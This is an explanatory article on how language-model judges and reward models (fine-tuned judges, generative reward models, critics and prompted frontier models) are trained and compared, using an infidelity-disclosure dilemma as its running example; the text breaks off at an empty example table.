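# Fine-tuned judges, generative reward models and critics compared with prompted frontier models

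## What the judges are and what a value-laden verdict requires

Language models produce far more text than people can read and grade, so developers hand much of the grading to other language models. A judge is a language model that evaluates an output with a score, a preference or a label. Judges rank chatbots on leaderboards, screen replies for harmful content, and supply the reward for training another model, called the policy model. A judge can be a leading general-purpose model that a user prompts with instructions for judging, or a model that a developer trains specifically to judge, using worked examples of evaluation or records of which responses people preferred.

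Whether a specially trained judge or a prompted frontier model works better is a fairly clear-cut question when the response is code that either runs or doesn't. It is much less clear-cut when the verdict is value-laden, meaning that it depends on what is good, harmful or fair, or on which goods matter more, and not on facts alone. Special training might improve a judge on such questions, but it might also tie the judge to the opinions and habits of whoever supplied the training data.

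### One case, five judges

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a close friend's partner is having an affair and the friend doesn't know, and asks whether to say something. Response A advises telling the friend, soon and in private, because friends owe each other honesty. Response B stresses the couple's privacy, and adds that the user may have misread the signs and that the partner should have the chance to confess first. Neither response contains a factual mistake. *DailyDilemmas* (2024), a collection of everyday dilemmas used to probe language models' values, includes nearly the same case, except that the unfaithful partner has sworn the user to secrecy. People disagree about whether to tell the friend. In YouGov's *Telling a Friend*, a poll of US adults from December 2024, 59% would definitely or probably tell a close friend, 26% probably or definitely would not, and 16% were unsure.

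A *prompted frontier judge* is a leading general-purpose model that its user has not trained to judge. It receives instructions, the question and one or both responses, and returns the output the instructions specify, such as just "A" or a page of argument ending in "A".

A *fine-tuned judge* is a language model trained further on examples of evaluation. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. Developers collect instructions and responses, along with evaluations from people or GPT-4, put them into a prompt template, and train an open model to reproduce the evaluations. Such a judge receives the infidelity question and its responses in that template and returns a verdict in the format of its training data, possibly with an explanation.

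A *scalar reward model* receives the question and a single response and returns one number, with no text. It might give 1.32 to response A and 0.50 to response B. Developers make one by adding a layer that turns a language model's internal state into a score, then training the model on preferences.

A *generative reward model* does the same job in text. For the infidelity case, it might write a paragraph on candour, the strength of the user's evidence and the risk to the friendship, and then name a winner. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) separates models that write critiques like this from simpler ones that use the probability of a word such as "yes" as the reward. Many generative reward models also fit the description of a fine-tuned judge.

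Finally, a *critic model* describes specific flaws in a response. For response A, it might return, "The response treats the affair as certain and never asks how the user knows," and for response B, "The response ignores the friend's possible exposure to infection." A critic need not name a winner, and if it doesn't, a person or another model has to decide how much each flaw matters.

### From preferences to a number

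Most scalar reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. With scores of 1.32 and 0.50, the gap is 0.82 and the probability that A is preferred is 0.69. Training adjusts the model to lower −ln P for the response the annotator chose. This penalty is 0.36 if the annotator chose A and 1.18 if the annotator chose B, and the larger penalty leads to a larger correction. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing, and a score of 1.32 means little by itself.

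In the American poll, 59 of every 85 respondents who gave a definite answer, or 69%, would tell. If annotators split the same way over responses A and B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(59/26), or 0.82. But the same gap would also fit a population in which every person wavers and picks A about seven times in ten, so nobody can tell from the two scores alone whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided.

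### Ways of asking for a verdict

Judges that produce text can work pairwise, choosing the better of two responses, or pointwise, scoring one response alone on a scale such as 1 to 5. In a case like this one, a pointwise judge can give both responses a 4, which is arguably the right result, but a pairwise prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" doesn't allow a tie.

Another weakness of pairwise verdicts is that they can depend on which response comes first. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, ran 21 judges on about 50,000 response pairs and had to exclude two of them from one analysis because of severe position bias. The standard remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order the second time. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, coded five possible verdicts from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. If a judge slightly favours A when A comes first (+1) and calls a tie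 when B does (0), the average is +0.5 and A wins.

There is also more in a judge's output than the score it prints. At the point where the score belongs, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Reading only the most likely score throws the rest away. The alternative is the expected score,

s = Σ x · p(x),

where x runs over the possible scores and p(x) is the probability of each. Say a judge gives response A probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 for scores of 3, 4 and 5, and gives response B probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.05 for scores of 2 to 5. The most likely score is 4 for both. The expected scores are 4.20 and 3.55. *TrustJudge* (2025) traces many inconsistencies between scores and comparisons to exactly this loss, and in the experiments of *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) the mean consistently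 beat the most likely score. The mean has its own blind spot, though: a judge split evenly between 2 and 5 gets the same 3.5 as one hesitating between 3 and 4, and on a moral question those are rather different situations.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the same idea gives the ratio of the probability on "yes" tokens to the total probability on "yes" and "no" tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this ratio as its baseline. Calculating it requires token probabilities from the provider, and the commercial interface examined in the paper returned them for only the top 20 tokens.

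### Setting up a prompted judge, and paying for it

The user of a prompted frontier judge has to choose the criteria, decide whether the model should reason before its verdict, run the comparison in both orders, and fix a model version. The prompt in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) is a minimal example, requiring exactly one character, A or B, with no explanation, under either a standard rubric (a written list of criteria) or stricter variants. The default instructions of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by pairwise verdicts, instead tell the judge to write its own answer first and then compare the responses on helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and gaps. Writing an answer first is a sensible check for a maths problem, but for the infidelity question it looks more like taking a side before the comparison starts.

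These choices change verdicts, and so does chance. Yorke had a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 judge a fixed set of two models' answers to 500 coding and maths prompts, at the setting meant to remove randomness. Rerunning the default setup moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Asking for the label alone, which also dropped several other instructions, changed 41.6%, mostly by turning wins and losses into ties. The two models were deliberately evenly matched, so there were many close calls, and these were the least stable. On a rerun, 43.4% of exact ties changed, compared with roughly 5% of the clearest verdicts. None of these prompts was a moral dilemma, but a pair like the honesty and privacy responses is plausibly a close call too.

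Swapping the order also doubles the number of paid calls, and Yorke's 17 runs took 17,000 of them. To make up for the weaknesses of fine-tuned judges, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 re-evaluate only the cases where the fine-tuned judge was uncertain, and this hybrid matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost. They name two drawbacks of relying on an outside model. Every text goes to another company (here, the details of somebody's affair), which is a privacy concern, and results from a closed model are difficult to reproduce. A provider can change the model behind a name or withdraw an old version, and scores may then shift for reasons unrelated to the responses. *ComplexIF* (2026), an instruction-following benchmark, gives an idea of how much scores can vary with the judge. On identical saved responses from 14 models, the average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 64.3% with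 GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. A user who holds the weights of a fine-tuned judge avoids per-call fees and silent updates but has to cover the cost of running the model.

### Noticing, weighing, and someone else's standard

A verdict of "A" runs together three separate achievements.

The judge has to notice that the user's evidence may be thin, that the friend's health may be at stake, and that a promise of secrecy matters. The annotator guidance for *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, gives a fair idea of what this involves. Under this guidance, a good response identifies the key considerations, notes conflicts between them, leaves out morally irrelevant factors, and avoids unwarranted assumptions about other people's motives or culture.

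A judge also has to weigh the differences it notices. Two judges can both notice that A is more candid and B more cautious, and still pick different winners. Cao and colleagues call the two steps perception and prioritisation, and in their data judges often agreed on the first but disagreed on the verdict. A rubric does not settle the weighing because, as they point out, it names criteria but leaves the judge to resolve conflicts between them. Numerical weights help in part. The prompt in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) requires at least 20 criteria per dilemma, each weighted from −3 to +3, and forbids reliance on any named moral theory. But language models write those rubrics, so the weights are the models' own.

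The third requirement, which matters most to anyone deploying a judge, is that the verdict should follow the standard of the person who commissioned it. If a counselling service's rule is that the chatbot must never press a user to disclose someone else's secret, B wins, whatever the judge would return without instructions. A judge that favours B by default will also pass this test, so a correct verdict here is weak evidence that the judge applied the rule. Only cases where the rule and the judge's default favour different responses can show that.

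Judges can fall back on their defaults even when given a sound rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a judge on a programming task that noted in its reasoning that one response failed a mandatory requirement for complete, reusable code, but still chose that response for its better explanation. A criterion such as "Respect the couple's privacy" is less explicit than that requirement, so it leaves a judge much more room to fall back on its defaults.

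### Why agreement means less when people disagree

Tests of judges mostly report how often the judge matches a reference label, which comes from people, a rule or a stronger model. For the infidelity pair, a majority vote gives the label A, so a judge that returns A gets full marks and one that returns B gets none. But only 69% of the people who take a side choose A, so a judge that gives a single verdict can agree with at most 69% of them. The label also depends on who votes. In a British poll, YouGov's *Older people are far more reluctant than younger Brits*, 81% of those aged 18 to 24 said they would tell a friend about a cheating partner, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

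The evidence suggests that annotators disagree mostly for substantive reasons, not out of carelessness that a majority vote would correct. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large preference datasets, found real divergence on over 30% of the pairs, and traced most of it to matters such as length, complexity, ambiguous requests and attitudes to refusal. Bradley-Terry models trained on that data still favoured one response in these pairs about as decisively as in pairs where annotators agreed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training combines people's unrecorded differences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the link for conflicting annotators. Under this rule, the order in which the model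 ranks two responses can depend on which other responses were in the pool.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to the question raters are asked. A rater who finds both answers reasonable must still pick one, and people and models may make that choice differently. They propose letting raters mark every reasonable option. In a test on toxic comments with five commercial models as judges, the judge ranked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

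Comparisons with human raters need similar care. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (programmers' notes on a change). They found that an earlier comparison had exaggerated GPT-4's advantage over human raters in judging how well the most disputed commit messages explained their changes. It had compared GPT-4 with the pooled human rating but humans with one another, which is a harder test. When each human was compared with the pooled rating of the others, GPT-4's advantage shrank. Across all three tasks, the best judges fell below the human baseline overall, and three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent gain.

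### What spoils the comparison

Even with good labels, comparing a trained judge with a prompted one often doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the base models usually differ too. Huang and colleagues compared fine-tuned judges of 7 or 13 billion parameters with GPT-4, so if a fine-tuned judge did worse, the reason may be its size rather than its specialisation. A clean test compares the same base model with and without the extra training.

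The amount of reasoning often differs too. In *RubricEval* (2026), which tests verdicts on single rubric items, the same two judges gained 8.4 and 6.7 percentage points in balanced accuracy when they reasoned first. The effect can reverse, so no fixed correction is available. In the experiments on expected scores, removing the written reasoning often improved results, because reasoning concentrates the probabilities on one score.

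Giving a rubric to only one side may distort a comparison the most. In *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested the same models on deliberately hard pairs with no rubric, with a rubric the model wrote itself, and with one written by people. GPT-5.1 scored 51.5%, 54.6% and 82.9% respectively. On the safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash went from 25.3% with its own rubric to 91.3% with the human one, under the same procedure. That difference is larger than most claimed for specialised training, and it involved no training. The no-rubric condition also left out explicit reasoning, so GPT-5.1's rise from 51.5% to 54.6% combines the effects of adding a rubric and adding reasoning. Its rise from 54.6% to 82.9% isolates the effect of the rubric's source.

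## How judges are fine-tuned on critiques and rubrics

A prompted judge gets its grading instructions with every call. Fine-tuning puts part of the grading standard into the model's weights by training it on example verdicts, and the standard it learns depends mostly on where those verdicts came from.

### From collected answers to a trained judge

In the basic method, developers collect responses and verdicts, put them into a template, and train a model to reproduce the verdicts. They take the material from logs of real conversations or public datasets, or generate it with a language model. The responses to each instruction have to differ in quality so that the judge can learn to tell better ones from worse ones. Most verdicts come with a written critique. Critiques take people a long time to write, so early developers mostly had a stronger model, known as the teacher, write them.

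The template matters because some of what a trained judge gains over its base model is just reliable formatting. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) found in *JudgeLM* that Vicuna-13B, one of their open base models, failed to return a usable pair of scores on 77% of their test questions before fine-tuning, while their fine-tuned judges never failed.

The simplest training objective is supervised fine-tuning. If x is the filled-in template and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the judgment, training lowers

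L_SFT = −Σ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. Say the judgment ends in a score of 4. If the model gave "4" a probability of 0.25 at that point, the token adds 1.39 to the loss, and at 0.90 it adds only 0.11. The sum usually runs over the judgment alone and leaves out the text being judged. The score is one token in a critique of perhaps two hundred, so most of the pressure falls on the wording of the critique.

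### Training on wrong judgments too

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model only judgments to copy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds judgments to avoid. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. For a judge, each training item holds an input x, a correct judgment y⁺ and an incorrect one y⁻, and the loss is

L_DPO = −ln σ(β[Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)]), with Δ(y) = ln π(y | x) − ln π_ref(y | x).

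Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets how much a change in probability affects the loss. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with βΔ in place of the reward model's score. At the start, both Δs are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the correct judgment by 3 and lowers that of the incorrect one by 5. The difference between the Δs is then 8, and the loss falls to 0.37.

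The loss would also be 0.37 if the correct judgment had become less likely by 2 and the incorrect one by 10. Adding a supervised term for the correct judgment penalises this drop in its likelihood. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) adds such a term, and *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) uses L_DPO + αL_SFT with a small α, to prevent over-optimisation.

In *FairJudge* (2026), a stronger teacher supplies the correct judgment in each pair, and the current judge or a weaker one supplies the other. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* instead samples one model repeatedly on two responses, where the preferred one is known, and sorts the judgments by whether they pick it. If every judgment favours the same response, it prompts the model with a hint at the right verdict and then with a hint at the wrong one.

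"Correct" means only that the verdict matches the reference label. If the label for the infidelity pair is A, a careful judgment in favour of B enters the data as y⁻, and DPO makes both its arguments and its verdict less likely. This is roughly what one wants for a maths problem, but in this case it trains the judge to treat a reasonable concern for privacy as an error.

### Prometheus

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) wanted an open judge that would score by whatever rubric the user supplied. For *Prometheus*, they wrote 50 rubrics themselves, then showed GPT-4 four at a time and asked it for a new one and then for paraphrases. After ten rounds they had 1,000 rubrics. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 relevant instructions, each with a reference answer worth 5 out of 5. For each instruction and each score from 1 to 5, they asked GPT-4 for a response that deserved that score and was the same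 length as the reference answer, with feedback explaining the score. They fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the resulting 100,000 examples, 20,000 for each score.

GPT-4 therefore received each score first and wrote a response to fit it, instead of grading an existing response. Keeping the counts and lengths equal across scores is sensible, because it stops the judge from learning that 4 is a safe guess or that longer answers are better. But a label of 2 means that GPT-4 tried to write a response that deserved a 2, which isn't quite the same as reading a response and giving it a 2. When GPT-4 did grade the test responses, its scores had a correlation of only about 0.74 with the assigned ones.

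An invented training example for the infidelity case, in the Prometheus form, might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task description | Write detailed feedback strictly according to the rubric, then give a whole number from 1 to 5. |
| Instruction | My close friend's partner is having an affair and my friend doesn't know. Should I say something? |
| Response to evaluate | Yes. Tell your friend soon, and in private. Friends owe each other honesty, and it will hurt more if it comes out later that you knew. |
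| Reference answer (score 5) | First ask yourself how you know. If you are sure, tell the partner that your friend needs to hear it this week, and that you will speak up if that doesn't happen. Your friend's health may be at risk, so don't let it drift. |
| Rubric: criterion | Does the response weigh the friend's interest in knowing against the couple's privacy and the strength of the evidence? |
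| Score 1 | Pushes one course of action and ignores every competing interest. |
| Score 2 | Mentions a competing interest only to dismiss it. |
| Score 3 | Argues one side well but omits something that could change the decision. |
| Score 4 | Weighs all three considerations but gives no workable next step. |
| Score 5 | Weighs all three and proposes a next step that fits them. |
| **Target output** | The response gives a clear reason for telling the friend and rightly suggests doing it in private. However, it takes the affair as established and never considers letting the partner confess first. So the overall score is 3. **Score: 3** |

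The model learns to produce the last row from all the other rows. In the real template, a fixed marker separates the feedback from the score.

The rubric in this example is fairly neutral between telling and keeping quiet, but the reference answer already specifies that the partner gets a week. This difference may matter a good deal. When Kim and colleagues removed the rubric from the 7-billion-parameter judge's input, the correlation on new rubrics fell from 0.847 to 0.745. When they removed the reference answer, it fell to 0.626. The judge apparently got more from comparing the response with the reference answer than from reading the rubric. If so, whoever writes the reference answer to a moral question has already done much of the weighing.

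The 13-billion-parameter judge matched GPT-4's scores about equally well on rubrics seen and unseen in training. Its Pearson correlation with those scores (1 is a perfect positive linear relation, 0 is no linear relation) was 0.861 on seen rubrics and 0.860 on 50 unseen ones, compared with 0.441 and 0.450 for its base model. This is weaker evidence of transfer to new criteria than it appears, because the new rubrics came from the same process as the old, according to the paper's text (one of its tables calls them hand-crafted), and so did the instructions and responses. On three question sets from elsewhere, also scored by GPT-4, the judge's correlations were only 0.466, 0.473 and 0.467. Kim and colleagues suspect that the style of the questions caused this drop of nearly half, since their training instructions were long and detailed and the outside ones were short.

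Prometheus did better when measured against human scores. On 45 items, none of them maths or coding, its scores correlated with people's at 0.897 and GPT-4's did at 0.882, a difference too small to mean much on so few items. Annotators preferred its feedback to GPT-4's in about 59% of comparisons. When they rejected it, they did so mainly because it was too critical.

Kim and colleagues also tested the judge on human preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which is closer to value-laden judgment. Training raised the 13-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy from 73.8% to 79.2%, but its accuracy on harmlessness fell from 87.9% to 82.8%. That is a drop from 51 to 48 of 58 pairs, and the smaller model gained two pairs, so this isn't good evidence that training made the models worse at judging harm. The results do suggest that training on 100,000 examples of rubric-based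 grading didn't reliably improve those judgments.

### Other teachers' labels: JudgeLM and Auto-J

JudgeLM's training examples contain no user-supplied rubric. Zhu and colleagues collected 105,000 questions from public sets, sampled pairs of answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score both answers and then give reasons. So unlike Prometheus, JudgeLM learned from verdicts on answers that GPT-4 had not written to order. The 100,000 training judgments cost about $4,000. JudgeLM prints its scores before its reasons, so users can save time by stopping it early, but the reasons can't influence the scores. In a small comparison, putting the reasons first hardly changed agreement with GPT-4 (75.5% against 75.9%), though it reduced the judge's preference for whichever answer came first.

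Zhu and colleagues dealt with that preference mainly by adding copies of training pairs with the answers swapped. They also trained on a mix of examples with and without reference answers, because a judge trained on only one kind did worse on the other. A user can steer the judge without retraining it by changing the reference answer. For example, a counselling service could supply a reference answer that keeps the secret.

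In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) built the training data for their judge, Auto-J, from public datasets in which people had already compared two responses, many of them to real users' questions. They sorted these comparisons into 58 scenarios, such as planning or creative writing. They wrote 332 criteria by hand and gave GPT-4 the relevant ones when it judged each pair. They then discarded every judgment that contradicted the human label, which left only 3,436 pairwise examples. The training data also included 960 critiques of single responses.

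Li and colleagues left the criteria out of Auto-J's input because the trained model tended to paraphrase them when they were included. Auto-J instead learned the criteria from GPT-4's critiques. This made the judge more general, but users can't read or edit the criteria because they are now encoded in the model's weights. On the developers' 1,392 test pairs, with ties allowed, Auto-J agreed with people on 55.0%, compared with 29.8% for its base model and 62.3% for GPT-4.

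The filter uses human labels to check GPT-4's judgments and drops any example where the two disagree. If the annotator of the infidelity pair chose B and GPT-4 chose A, the filter drops that pair. As a result, the judge is never trained on the human verdicts that GPT-4 disagreed with, and contested cases are presumably the most likely to be removed.

### Merged judges and self-taught judges

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) addressed a practical limit of the first Prometheus, which could only score single responses. For *Prometheus 2*, they paired up the five existing responses to each instruction, took the higher-scored one as the winner, and had GPT-4 write a comparison, which gave 200,000 pairwise examples. They trained one judge on scores and another on pairs, and then combined the weights. In the simplest version, every weight of the final model is an average,

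θ_final = αθ_score + (1 − α)θ_pair.

The published judges use a variant of this. With Mixtral-8x7B as the base model, the merged judge chose the human-preferred response 79.2% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. The figure was 75.3% after joint training on both kinds of data and 74.6% for the base model with no judge training. Merging two judges trained on the same format didn't help, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two tasks. Nobody has a good explanation for why merging beats joint training, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. On the 58 harmlessness pairs, the merged judge got 56 right, five more than its base model and the same number as the GPT-4 version they tested. They also acknowledge that judges trained on one or two formats become less able to evaluate in others, whereas a prompted proprietary model needs only a new prompt.

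*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) trains a judge without human preference labels. For each human-written instruction, a model writes a normal response, then a slightly different instruction and a good response to that new instruction. The second response is well written but answers the wrong question, so the researchers can label it the loser. The judge, a Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters, writes 15 judgments per pair, and the researchers add one that picks the right winner to the training set. Each round retrains the original Llama-3 model on judgments from the latest version, except the first round, which uses judgments from Mixtral.

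After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. Agreement with people on another benchmark, MT-Bench, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The method also still uses some human input. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many self-trained judges keep human-written prompts or human-defined judging formats. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) warns that repeated rounds may amplify the starting model's biases.

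The safety results are the most relevant to value-laden judgment. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on different kinds of data. Its accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs rose from 69.2% to 87.0% with human preferences about harmlessness, and to 85.3% with synthetic pairs built from coding questions. Coding questions teach nothing about harm, so most of the gain must come from something else, probably practice at reasoning to a verdict and sticking to the question. For the infidelity prompt, a response to the wrong question might explain how to tell a friend about a lost job. Spotting that is useful, but it gives the judge no practice in weighing honesty against privacy.

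### What changed in 2025 and 2026

All of these results come from base models and teachers that developers have long since replaced. The later judges train on far more data, rely less on copying a teacher's critiques, and cover more tasks and languages.

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained FARE, a pair of judges with 8 and 20 billion parameters, on 2.5 million samples, 25 times as many as Prometheus had. The samples cover pairwise choices, single ratings, finding the faulty step in a solution, and checking answers with or without a reference. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets with human or frontier-model annotations, including safety data. The rest came from programmatically inserted errors and from questions with known answers. For each sample, the judge writes four judgments, and the researchers pick a correct one at random and fine-tune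 the judge on it, repeating the process with each batch. They remove the critique from a fixed share of the examples so that the judge learns only from the verdict in those cases.

The paper reports the untrained base model and a prompted frontier model alongside the judge:

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B (base) | FARE-20B | GPT-5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (reasoning) | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
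| ReasoningJudgeBench | 50.5 | 57.1 | 79.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 87.0 |
| RM-Bench (resisting stylistic bias) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| When2Call (tool use) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| ProcessBench (finding the faulty step) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| VerifyBench-Hard (checking against a reference) | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |

Training helped on every benchmark, and it brought a small model level with GPT-5 on two of them. Those two test narrow skills for which Xu and colleagues could produce large amounts of training data. On the broader reasoning tests, the gap to GPT-5 is three to five times the gain from training. These benchmarks mostly test answers that are right or wrong, so FARE's results are little evidence of how well it judges contested values, even though its training data included some safety data.

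*M-Prometheus* (2025) applied the Prometheus 2 method to other languages. An earlier multilingual judge, Hercule, was trained on translated data in six languages. *M-Prometheus* instead uses data written in the target languages, and reports that the resulting judges outperform Glider, an earlier open judge. This seems sensible for moral questions, because a translated dataset carries over the original's assumptions about matters such as what friends owe each other.

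Other recent work makes rubric judges smaller and more efficient. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains 1.7-billion-parameter models to answer yes or no to each rubric item. *RubriX* (2026) addresses the problem that a normal judge has to reread the whole rubric on every call. By its measurements, an 8-billion-parameter judge with a 32,000-token context can hold at most 20 score levels of 1,500 tokens each. It proposes a judge that doesn't generate its verdict token by token.

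### What a judge inherits from its teacher

In Prometheus, GPT-4 supplied the labels and also chose most of the criteria, the situations in which they came up, and the reference answers. A judge trained on such data can learn which considerations to mention as well as which verdicts to give.

A fine-tuned judge doesn't have to inherit every fault of its teacher. JudgeLM's largest version agreed with human labels on 75.2% of an outside test set, where its teacher GPT-4 had scored 66.5% in an earlier paper. It was also more consistent than GPT-4 when the order of the answers changed. These results are plausible because a teacher's random errors tend to cancel out over 100,000 examples, and swapping the answers in training removes a bias the developers knew about.

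A consistent moral leaning is different because more labels from the same teacher under the same prompt cannot correct it. In that sense, the teacher's values limit the judge. Suppose the teacher favours disclosure in 80% of cases like the infidelity one. The supervised loss is lowest when the judge also gives disclosure a probability of 0.80, and more data of the same kind only brings it closer to that figure. If a user then takes the most likely verdict, the judge favours disclosure every time and is more one-sided than its teacher.

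However, the cap depends on how the teacher behaves under the labelling prompt, not on everything it could do. A developer can tell the teacher to follow the counselling service's rule against pressing for disclosure, and if it complies, the judge learns the rule. The teacher's tendencies then matter where the rule is vague, or where the teacher fails to follow it without any sign of this. Human labels can also lift the cap if they replace the teacher's verdicts. If they are used only as a filter, as in Auto-J, they can only remove examples.

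Judges that learn from their own correct judgments don't need a teacher, but their starting model limits them in a similar way. If a case is labelled B and the model reaches B only 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of FARE's four attempts matches the label is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, compared with 94% for a case on which the model is evenly split. The method therefore discards most of the examples that would have changed the model's verdicts. The 15 attempts in Self-Taught Evaluators raise the chance to 54%, which still leaves out nearly half of such cases. In maths this loses some hard problems, but on questions of values it means that the model trains mostly on verdicts it was already likely to give.

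### What developers' own tests can show

A developer's test can show that the judge has learned to reproduce the kind of label it was trained on, in the required format. It is also the best way to learn which part of the setup mattered, since developers can change one thing at a time and hold the base model fixed. For this reason, the experiment that removed Prometheus's reference answers is more informative than Prometheus's headline correlation.

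Rankings of the judges are much less reliable. Prometheus beat GPT-4 by 0.86 to 0.74 on its own test set, although GPT-4 had produced all the labels. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, Prometheus had trained on the same kind of data, while GPT-4 had to infer the target score it had been given when it produced the data. On the three outside test sets, GPT-4 was far ahead, with scores between 0.84 and 0.95. But those sets used GPT-4's own scores from other runs as the reference, which favoured GPT-4 as heavily as the first test had favoured Prometheus.

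Inherited values are the hardest for such tests to detect. The 2026 study of small rubric judges uses GPT-4o's verdicts both to train the judges and to score them. This is a reasonable way to test whether a tiny model can stand in for a large one. But if GPT-4o favoured disclosure, a judge that copied that preference perfectly would score 100%, and a judge without that preference would lose marks.

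## Reward models that write out reasoning before scoring

A scalar reward model outputs only a score, so a user can't tell whether it reflects the candour of the advice, its brevity or its confident tone, and running the model again gives the same score. A reward model that writes out its reasoning can work through particular points before scoring. Its text also varies from run to run, so a user can sample several judgments and combine them. Prometheus and JudgeLM learned to write critiques by imitating GPT-4's. Newer judges mostly generate their own reasoning during training, and developers reward them when the verdict is correct.

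### The probability of "Yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, kept the single number but changed where it comes from. They fine-tuned a language model to check a solution step by step and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The reward is the probability of "Yes" at that point,

r(x, y) = p("Yes" | x, y, v),

where x is the problem, y is the solution and v is the written check, which the model has just produced. A different check can lead to a different probability, so they sampled K checks and took the average:

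r_K(x, y) = (1/K) Σ p("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ), usually with K = 32.

In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution overlooked the word "each" and took the discount off $10 instead of $20. A verifier that returned only a score gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier wrote out the price of the bundle, found the mistake and gave the solution 0.0015. When a verifier with 9 billion parameters chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to grade-school problems, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

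The researchers generated training checks by showing a model a correct reference solution, and kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. Without the reference solution, many of the checks that passed this filter were still poor, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. All the tasks were maths or string manipulation, where reference solutions are easy to get. The infidelity question has no reference solution, and "Is the answer correct?" is the wrong thing to ask about a response to it.

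### DeepSeek-GRM

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model meant for questions without a checkable answer. The model reads a question with one or more responses and writes principles suited to that question. It then critiques each response by those principles and scores it with a whole number from 1 to 10. For the infidelity question, it might write that good advice should respect the friend's interest in knowing, take account of the weak evidence, and suggest something the user can do.

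Writing principles doesn't always help. In a preliminary test on difficult chat pairs, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own, and 77.8% with principles filtered to keep only those that had led to correct scores. Gemma-2-27B, the base model of DeepSeek-GRM, scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% respectively. The filter used the labels of the same pairs, which gave the filtered principles an unfair advantage, but the test still suggests that the choice of principles matters.

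Training has two stages. In the first, a model judges each question several times, and the researchers keep only the judgments that rank the labelled best response strictly first. They also drop questions that every attempt got right, as too easy. The model makes one extra attempt with the right answer in the prompt, although judgments written with this hint sometimes skip the real critique. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the remaining judgments.

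The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes new principles, critiques and scores, and gets a reward of +1 if the labelled best response scores higher than every other response and −1 otherwise. A tie for the highest score therefore counts as a failure, even in the infidelity case, where it would be defensible. When there is only one response, its score has to equal the label.

Principles accounted for a fair part of the result. Without them, the average over four benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

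### Voting over repeated judgments

Each run of DeepSeek-GRM can produce different principles, and so different scores. To combine k runs, Liu and colleagues add up the scores for each response:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + Sᵢₖ.

"Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling" runs the reward model several times on the same responses and adds up the scores, shuffling the responses before each run to avoid position bias. It also trains a second model, the meta reward model, to estimate how likely each judgment's scores are to agree with the reference label. Only the judgments with the highest estimates, usually half of them, count towards the sum.

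With invented numbers, four runs on the infidelity case might look like this:

| Run | Main principle | Score for A | Score for B | Meta model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
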